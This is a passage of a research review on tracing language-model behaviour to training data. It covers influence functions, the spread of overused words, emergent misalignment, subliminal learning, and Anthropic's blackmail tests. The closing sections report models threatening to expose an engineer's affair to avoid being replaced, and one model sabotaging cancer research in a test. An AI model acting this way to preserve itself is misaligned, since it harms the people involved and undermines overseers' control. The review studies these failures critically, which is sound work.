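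Documents that give the method for finding a slope, as a formula or as computer code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Often the same documents appeared for different slope questions. Across the 5 million documents, the scores for one slope question correlated with the scores for another, whereas the scores for different factual questions mostly did not. Some of the correlation came from the layout of the steps, but questions that looked like the math problems and needed no reasoning mostly did not produce it.

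Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on most factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues take this as evidence that the models apply general procedures. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. A model that draws on a broad range of text should show the reverse. This result may be noise, since the top document for the question with the most extreme result was unrelated to that question.

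Another possible explanation is that the models do recall answers, but from documents so rare that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them. The researchers think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, and they point out that the highly ranked documents were relevant.

The study suggests that anyone explaining reasoning errors by frequency should count documents that demonstrate the method rather than documents that contain the particular problem. This count is close to task frequency, which predicted that GPT-4 would fail at rare ciphers. It would not explain why GPT-J multiplied better with 24 than with 23, since the method is the same for both. It also cannot identify which slope problems a model will get wrong, because the number of documents about slopes is the same for all of them.

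The study also provides more evidence about success than failure, because the researchers chose tasks that the models usually solve. A model that has not learned a method well might still rely on remembered answers, and its errors might then depend on how common each problem is. More documents of a generally useful kind are not always better. Code was overrepresented both among the documents that most helped the reasoning answers and among those that most hurt them. To show that a shortage of worked methods causes errors, researchers would have to remove documents that contain them, retrain the model, and test whether it gets worse at new problems.

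### Text search and the source of a fact

A plain text search is often the better way to find where a corpus states a fact. The usual choice is BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) used BM25 as a baseline for methods that use a model's gradients, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that BM25 did better.

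In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, then searched all 365 million passages in C4 for text related to 5,415 facts. Their influence method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient so that all the gradients can be stored. The compressed gradients still took up 87 terabytes. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The table shows the results for each method's ten highest-ranked passages.

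| Method | Facts with a passage that states them in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was better at finding text that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding text that influenced the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact influenced the model less (0.52 percent) than the sentences TrackStar chose (0.90 percent).

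Statements of a fact may still have taught the model a lot. The extra training step measures what the finished model can still learn, and the model may have learned a common fact long before. Chang and colleagues found fewer passages that state the fact among the top results for the most common facts, and they suggest this earlier learning as one cause. They also found that the two methods agreed more as models got larger and trained longer.

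Influence scores are more useful for wrong answers, where there may be no true statement to search for. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 1,592 of the facts. For 28.5 percent of these, TrackStar found a passage that supported the supposedly wrong answer, and many of those answers turned out to be right. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's job as "actor" where the answer key had "comedian". Far more of the top passages matched only part of the question, such as one of the names in it, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information. It may guess correctly in the same way, from passages that the relevant document count leaves out. When it named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a political scientist in California whose first name is also Alemayehu.

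Text search can also mislead, because a passage can share nearly all of a query's words and still conflict with it. In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), the query described a media network with more than 100 million monthly visitors, but BM25's second result put the figure at over 95 million. BM25 also did much worse on paraphrased queries.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the text that a fact depends on. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one of the two. For each fact that the original model knew and the retrained one did not, they looked at the original model's ten most influential sentences. With the best method, sentences that mention both parts made up at most 35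 percent of the top ten in one corpus and 26 percent in another. BM25 did worse, which seems to contradict Chang's result. But the main ranking subtracted the score for a wrong answer from the score for the right one, which for BM25 cancels out most of the words and leaves little more than the name of the answer. BM25 did much better without the subtraction.

Before the removal, the model trained on Wikipedia recalled about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported at least ten times. After retraining without the supporting sentences, it lost 261 of them but still got about 60 percent right, more than co-occurrence counts alone would suggest. Some supporting sentences may have escaped the filter, for instance because they used a name that the researchers had not listed. The model may also have ranked the right answer first because of related facts or because that answer was common.

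### Checking influence scores by retraining

All of these uses depend on accurate scores, and some results have been discouraging. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied EK-FAC and their own method to Pythia-2.8B. For a reply about an AI assistant's goals, taken from Grosse's study, neither method ranked any obviously relevant text at the top. This is weak evidence against either method, because the test used only 400 sequences, which may have included nothing relevant.

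More worryingly, EK-FAC sometimes gave different results when Kreer and colleagues reran it with the same settings, probably because it samples the model's own outputs to estimate the curvature. In another test, the team fine-tuned a tiny language model 100 times on random halves of a dataset and compared the actual losses with those the scores predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for a method that ignores curvature, so the computationally demanding part of the formula barely improved the predictions in this test.

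Retraining is also a noisy standard, because two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, and those differences can easily hide the effect of a single document. In tests with image models, Kreer's team found that each method's accuracy in predicting the results of retraining varied a lot with the random seed. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, build this randomness into the definition of influence. They report that their method reliably detects examples planted in Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-tuning data to steer the model's opinions.

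Researchers also apply influence scores to post-training data, including data that causes misalignment, where retraining takes much less compute. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied how often they decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 percent of training examples that should most encourage this behavior and the 2.5 percent that should most discourage it. Then they deleted these examples or doubled their weight and trained again. The formula is meant to predict the effects of roughly this kind of change, but the effects were small and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Trying other weights did not help.

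Rewriting the same examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the replies with ones that decline to answer, the models declined more often. Replies that encourage answering had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. The scores therefore identified examples that matter for the behavior but did not reliably predict the effect of leaving them out. Someone who blames a behavior on its most influential examples is usually claiming that the model would behave differently without them.

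The strongest support for influence scores comes from research on grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five small models on Wikipedia and ranked its sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical skills. One skill is recognizing that "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct and "noticed herself" is not. For each skill, they set aside the sentences that directly contain the construction and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. After retraining, accuracy on new test sentences fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. The extra loss appeared for all 15 skills in all five models and ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

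The damage was also mostly limited to the targeted skill. Removing the influential sentences for one skill lowered accuracy on that skill by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3. Removing sentences selected by BM25 did less harm, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result. Sentences that directly contain the construction made up less than a fifth of the 60,000 most influential for 14 of the 15 skills, and about a third for the other. Counting the construction would therefore miss most of the influential sentences. However, the largest losses were generally on skills that the models had barely learned in the first place, and the models are tiny, with about 67 million parameters each.

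Ruis and colleagues got a similar result with a larger model, which had 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell significantly more when they retrained it without the most influential fine-tuning examples than when they retrained it without randomly chosen ones.

Dai and colleagues and Luo's team each removed about 2.5 percent of the training data, but removal worked only for Dai's team, and it is not obvious why. One possible reason is that Luo's models may have already learned during pretraining when to decline a question, while Dai's models had to learn grammar from the corpus alone. Another is that Dai's team scored each training sentence by how much it favored a correct sentence over a nearly identical wrong one, which canceled out most of the subject matter's influence. In tests by Sindlinger's team, this kind of comparison was essential for two of four grammatical constructions. Grosse's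 team did not make this comparison for the replies about shutdown and power, and nobody has retrained a model of that size without the highest-ranked stories and articles.

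## Habits learned after pretraining

Some of a model's habits, from favorite words to broad misbehavior, appear only in post-training, so the pretraining corpus alone cannot explain them.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. After users complained in November 2025 that the model had become overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking its replies for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words. After the launch of GPT-5.1, "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

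ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated in replies that used the "Nerdy" personality, an option that added instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. These replies made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy reply had about 78 times as many mentions as any other reply. OpenAI reasoned that if the models had simply picked up a broad internet trend, the mentions would have been spread fairly evenly across replies.

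This rules out a habit that affects all replies equally, but the corpus could still be the cause. Goblins may appear more often in playful, nerdy writing than in other writing. If so, a model that had only learned to imitate such writing would also mention them more when told to be nerdy. OpenAI could have checked this by giving the same instructions to a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, but it reports no such test.

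OpenAI next compared how the rewards used in reinforcement learning scored replies to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Training on this reward would tend to make the words more common, but the percentage does not show how much higher the scores were, so it cannot show how much of the increase the reward caused.

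The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. This rise is the best evidence against a pure corpus explanation, because pretraining had already ended and its corpus could not have caused it. The similar increases also fit OpenAI's conclusion that the habit spread from the Nerdy setting to others, although something else in the same training run could have raised mentions in both.

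Replies from one model can also become training examples for the next. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the conversations used to train GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off.

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The drop is weak evidence about the cause, because the setting had produced two thirds of the mentions and removing it would have lowered the total whatever the cause. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. The company had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins.

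The missing test is counterfactual retraining, which here means training the same model again without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also doesn't report how often goblins appear in the pretraining corpus. That count might help explain why the habit involved goblins rather than, say, wizards, since a reward can only reinforce words that a model already sometimes produces.

### "Delve" and other overused words

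Researchers outside the companies have studied a similar habit with less access. ChatGPT became known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate", and Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, asked whether its training text could explain this. They first looked for words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, excluding words like "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. Of 50 words whose rise was unexplained, ChatGPT used 21 significantly more often than the human authors had.

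OpenAI does not publish its corpus, so Juzek and Ward compared ChatGPT's word frequencies with those in four large collections of text. The table shows occurrences per million words for four of the 21 words.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Biomedical abstracts | Preprint abstracts | News and transcripts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
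| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 1,048.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in such text would hardly ever write "delves". The comparison is less clear for "surpasses", "surpassing", "realm" and "boasts", which were less frequent in ChatGPT-3.5's output than in at least one of the four collections.

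Some people suggested that "delve" is more common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where companies recruit people to rate model replies. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of English from around the world. However, most countries' samples had only about a million words, too few to measure a word that appears once per million.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward turned to training on human preferences, in which people compare replies and developers train the model toward the ones they prefer. They had two versions of Llama 3.2, one before post-training and one after, continue the same 9,853 biomedical abstracts. The later version used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, against 4.3 for the earlier one. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, but the 0.6 figure represents only one or two occurrences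 in the whole sample, so the size of that increase is very uncertain. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. In each pair, one abstract had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries where companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings from those who passed the attention checks. People chose the version with more of the words 52.4 percent of the time.

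The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than it looks. The main test treated all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between pairs, gave the same 52.4 percent with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Juzek and Ward tested that estimate against zero rather than 50 percent. It is only one and a half standard errors above 50 percent, so the data are compatible with an even split.

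Post-training also includes stages without human ratings, and these may spread overused phrases too. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes collections of model-written text made for comparison with human writing. The phrase "a testament to the" appears 163 times per million words in the generated English text and never in the matching human collection. Models that had gone through only pretraining seldom or never used it. The paper suggests that developers train new models on text from older ones, which would pass such phrases along.

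In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tracked the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" through separate stages of training. The phrase appeared 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely in the answers of five commercial models as in human writing. In five families of open models, it became more common after training on example conversations. In the two families with a released version that was also trained on preferences, it was even more common in that version. Most of the open models still used the phrase less than people did, so the same general kind of training can lead to very different rates of use.

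Peng's team also tested five reward models, programs that score replies during training, by rewriting answers as "Y, not X" and comparing the scores of the two versions. When the context did not call for the contrast, three of the models scored the original wording higher in 68 to 77 percent of the comparisons that did not tie, while one tended to score the reordered version higher. This scoring is a plausible source of the habit, but the team describes its training evidence as observational. It recommends retraining with edited preference data to find out which stage or data causes the rise.

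### Broad misbehavior from narrow examples

Post-training can also produce habits much more harmful than overusing a favorite word. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad examples of one narrow kind also misbehaves on unrelated questions. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) traces the finding to Betley and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on insecure code also produced replies in favor of harming people. Other researchers got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

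In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model judged more than 95 percent of replies aligned before this training and about 45 percent misaligned afterwards. Some of the questions were requests for safety advice, where a misaligned reply may just be more bad advice. But the model also gave misaligned replies to questions about its opinions and worldview.

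Fine-tuning does not change the pretraining corpus, so a prediction based on how much harmful text the corpus contains would be the same before and after. The amount of harmful text might still predict which models are most easily affected. One common explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model learns to imitate harmful characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens one of them. If so, a corpus with more harmful characters might make the effect stronger.

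In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed in how much they contained about AI systems, and in whether added documents showed those systems behaving well or badly. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models became broadly misaligned, and no corpus gave consistently better results. Even the model trained on extra stories of well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" to a hypothetical ruler of the world. The team trained only one model on each corpus. They also varied only text about AI, so other kinds of harmful text could still matter.

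Counting the bad examples in the fine-tuning data doesn't predict failures any better. Betley and colleagues found that models did not become broadly misaligned when the prompts gave an educational reason for the insecure code, even though the number of insecure programs was the same. Paulo and colleagues found slightly more misalignment when they trained on a random 5 percent of their bad advice than when they used all of it.

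Training examples can cause misbehavior even when none of them is bad. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex is normal, such as breeding farm animals, after removing the few that a judge considered misaligned. They then asked the models about equal treatment of men and women, for instance at work. The share of misaligned replies rose from 0.6 to 3.4 percent before training to between 29 and 51 percent afterwards. Training on advice to keep and share research data had a similar but smaller effect on questions about users' private data.

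Bakman's team wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, which made the error more likely. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. The misbehavior stayed mostly within the matching subject, so general safety tests hardly detected it. Mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding good examples from the affected subject did. Counting good and bad examples will miss this problem if each example is judged on its own, because the same advice can be right for one question and wrong for another.

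### Which examples cause emergent misalignment

Influence functions do not require anyone to define what makes an example bad. Paulo and colleagues used them to rank their examples of career advice by how much each contributed to misaligned replies. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, repeating each experiment 12 times with different random seeds. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is.

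| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence scores therefore predicted the direction of the change, which the same kind of score failed to do when Luo and colleagues deleted examples to change how often a model declines to answer. But removing the top-scoring fifth of examples reduced misalignment only slightly, so no small group of examples was responsible for it. Models trained only on low-scoring examples still became misaligned, though less so.

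The scores were informative across the whole range. Paulo's team trained a separate model on each tenth of the data. Misalignment was about 20 percentage points higher after training on the most influential tenth than on a random tenth, and about 20 points lower after training on the least influential.

The researchers found no readable property that explained the ranking as well. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. An example's length and the model's loss on it were also poor predictors. Harmfulness was more useful when half of the data was good advice. In that case, WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly,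 and filtering with it changed misalignment about as much as filtering by influence.

The most influential examples also differed between models. Influence scores from different training runs of one model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, misalignment generally changed less than when they used OLMo's own scores. All the models were given the same text, so properties of the text alone can't fully explain these differences.

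*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the first study, supports the main result. It used data that was half harmless and half harmful, with the harmful half including bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty math solutions. In tests on Qwen and Llama models, removing the highest-ranked examples lowered ratings of how "evil" the retrained model was. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a model rated more evil than one trained on all the data. For insecure code, the model trained on the full data scored about 1 out of 100, and the one trained on the selected examples scored roughly ten times as high.

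Kowal's team also tried to make influence scores depend less on a reply's general subject matter. For a reply about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech, ordinary scores highlighted text about legal terms, tax relief and food. The team got better results by measuring each example's influence on a direction inside the model associated with evil replies, rather than on one particular reply. These scores highlighted text about subjects such as crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

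These successes all come from datasets that researchers built to cause misalignment. Results on ordinary post-training data are less encouraging. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Lee and colleagues (2026) used several attribution methods to remove the top 10 or 25 percent of documents for each of seven OLMo 3 behaviors. For six behaviors, this worked no better than removing random documents.

Some researchers try to predict the damage before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses similar predictions to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations that passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. In one audit of GPT-4.1, misalignment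 rose by 0.09 with this filtering and by 0.13 without it. It rose by 0.21 when half of the data was removed at random, so the smaller dataset did not explain the improvement.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The bad advice in these experiments at least looks like bad advice. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

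1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

One of Nief's experiments trained a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model whose favorite animal was the wolf. The share of the student's replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent, although the word "wolf" never appeared in its training data. A count of words or topics would not distinguish these lists from those of a teacher with no favorite animal.

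The numbers carry a statistical trace of the teacher's preference. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the effect depends on the tokens where teacher and student would predict different digits. Masking those tokens during training removed the effect. However, an investigator can't find them from the text alone, because that requires knowing what both models would predict.

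Nief's team argues that the effect is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, but disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. The number of added parameters that worked best also differed between animals. The student's instructions had to be similar in training and testing. In the wolf experiment, both stages used Qwen's standard opening instructions. When the researchers left them out of the test, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent.

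Subliminal learning is fragile, but it is not rare. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning of animal preferences in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, though OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method.

Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favorite animal paraphrased text while keeping its meaning, and filters removed paraphrases that revealed the preference. Two of five preferences still passed strongly to the student models, two passed weakly, and one did not pass. The paper notes that slight differences in meaning may have survived the filters.

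Most of these experiments concern favorite animals, so they provide little evidence about how often dangerous traits spread this way. Bakman and colleagues do cite Cloud's work as showing that a student can become misaligned after training on unrelated data from a misaligned teacher. Such a case would be harder to diagnose than the goblins, because OpenAI could search its training data for the word, while a search for "wolf" in the lists of numbers would find nothing.

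## Whether stories about hostile AI make models misbehave

In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude models often resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic has blamed the training corpus. One explanation is that the corpus contains many stories about AI systems that turn on people, and that models trained on these stories behave like the characters in them. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It differs from most frequency explanations, in which models fail because the corpus contains too little of the right text.

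### The blackmail tests

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's email. The emails showed that another system was about to replace it, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic also tested 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the results for five of them. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

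These rates don't show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left them a choice between failure and harm. In the original test, they also encouraged Opus 4 to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. According to Anthropic's safety report, quoted in Fortune (2025), the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any. Still, it usually didn't accept its replacement, even though it had gone through safety training and could have done so.

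### Anthropic's explanation

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses:

1. Anthropic's training in helpful, honest and harmless behavior had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. The behavior had spread from other parts of training, such as those meant to improve the model's capabilities.
3. Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior, the behavior it had learned from the corpus.

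They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations with users, whereas in the blackmail tests the model used tools and acted on its own. Kutasov's team suggests that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it in the way the corpus made likely. They write that it most likely learned how an AI would behave from science fiction.

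Three results support this account. The first comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved fairly often when the prompt called the AI "Claude", and much more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had shaped the character called Claude, and that the model behaved worse when it played someone else.

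For the second result, the researchers took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction. The stories showed AI systems acting in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less than a model that hadn't been trained on the stories.

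In the third result, training on a larger collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The collection combined such stories with documents about the constitution, written to look like blog posts, academic papers and other ordinary text. The stories contributed to the improvement, since adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about an AI handling difficult conversations calmly.

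### The evidence for a gap in training

Anthropic claims that the blackmail came from pretraining and that safety training failed to remove it. It also claims that stories about hostile AI are the part of the corpus that caused the blackmail.

The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. One model in the document experiments resorted to blackmail in more than 60 percent of tests after only pretraining and fine-tuning on generic chat transcripts. It had not yet had reinforcement learning, so a drive that emerges in reinforcement learning isn't needed to explain the blackmail. The transcripts came from one of Anthropic's production training runs and may have passed on some habits of a more fully trained model, but generic chat is an unlikely source of blackmail.

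A gap in safety training would also explain a result from another Anthropic team. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that standard safety training made a model behave well in chat but left it misaligned in tasks where it acted on its own.

The case against the second hypothesis is weaker. Kutasov's team ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model and found that misalignment fell during training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of this work for the public, describes a similar run in which the misalignment rate fell only slightly and soon leveled off. Both runs concentrated on safety training, so they can't show what happens when most of a model's reinforcement learning is on coding or other tasks, which is what the second hypothesis is about.

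### The evidence against the stories

The second claim is much harder to establish. Lermen (2026), in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, accepts that some misbehavior probably comes from characters in the corpus but doubts that they are mostly hostile AIs. ("Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it into existence.) The model may instead have learned from the many stories in which one person blackmails another, and taken the role of the disgruntled employee. Training on many stories about good behavior could suppress blackmail learned this way too.

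*Story Imprinting* (2026) makes this alternative more plausible. It reports that models fine-tuned on stories about human characters pick up traits from those characters. For example, some of the models gave harmful advice after a user insulted them, although the stories never described the model or any other assistant.

The scenario may also have prompted the blackmail directly. When a story reveals an affair just before a dismissal, the affair usually matters to the plot, and the tests gave the model little else to use. A model that had learned only how stories work might continue this one with blackmail whether the character facing dismissal was an AI or a human.

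A commenter on Lermen's post defends Anthropic's inference. Stories about well-behaved AI changed the model's behavior even after later training, so the commenter argues that pretraining text can clearly have this kind of effect and that hostile stories are a plausible source of the misbehavior. This is a fair argument that pretraining text can affect behavior, but it gives less support to the claim about hostile stories, because the improvement would be just as likely if the model had been imitating human blackmailers.

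Fixing a behavior does not show what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues got their most striking improvement from training data that contained no stories, only conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced its misalignment rate, averaged over three tests, from 22 to about 1 percent. Since this improvement does not show that bad advice caused the misalignment, the improvement from good stories does not show that bad stories caused it.

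The result does not refute the story explanation either, since good post-training might override a habit from any source. The two improvements, from 22 to 1 percent and from 65 to 19 percent, come from different models and tests, so comparing them does not show how much more effective advice is than stories.

The test with different names has the same limitation. If safety training is tied to the name "Claude", the model should behave worse under another name whether it then imitates hostile machines or human blackmailers. A more informative test would be to rewrite the emails so that the company is about to dismiss a human employee, and have a model that has only been pretrained continue the story. If the human used blackmail as often as the AI had, there would be little reason to blame stories about AI.

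The experiment with 14 million tokens of stories also lacks a control trained on different stories. The comparison model skipped this stage of training, so any fiction about decent characters, including human ones, might have had a similar effect. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly what the stories need to contain.

### The missing count

Nobody has counted the stories about hostile AI in Claude's training corpus or shown that models trained on more of them resort to blackmail more often. In this respect, the explanation is less developed than those for rare facts and ciphers, which started from corpus counts.

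*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) comes closest, by counting phrases that an AI would use about itself. "As an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, and appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, another pretraining corpus. In one collection of post-training conversations, it appears 2,664 times per billion. So during pretraining a model learns about AI mostly from descriptions of it, and only later learns to speak as an AI. This fits the idea that a model without enough post-training would fall back on those descriptions, but the counts do not measure how many of them are hostile.

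Even a good count of stories about hostile AI would not explain the difference between Claude models. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, and the internet presumably contains as many of these stories as before. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive than it seems, because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. Models pretrained after Anthropic published the test may also have learned about it from their corpora. Even so, the improvement came from changes to training and not from a drop in the number of stories.

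The number of good examples also predicted misbehavior poorly. Kutasov's team first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in situations much like the tests. The misalignment rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they trained on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, although the assistant behaved well in both sets.

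The effect of the advice conversations also depended on the quality of the replies. The team had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, barely lower than with no advice data.

### How the claim grew

*Teaching Claude Why* presents the role of science fiction as a hypothesis. Anthropic was more direct in a post on X, where it said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

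The headlines went further, including The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, which repeated a TechCrunch report. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), is similar, although the article quotes the researchers' words "most likely learned".

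These headlines attribute the claim to Anthropic, which is fair because the company made it in a post on X. But a reader could conclude that Anthropic had traced the blackmail to particular stories, when it had only shown that adding different stories helped. The Next Web says partway through its article that the explanation may be incomplete, but ends by treating the stories as the cause. It also describes the remedy as fiction about AI characters in the same kind of predicament, whereas Kutasov and colleagues stress that their stories did not target the test scenarios.

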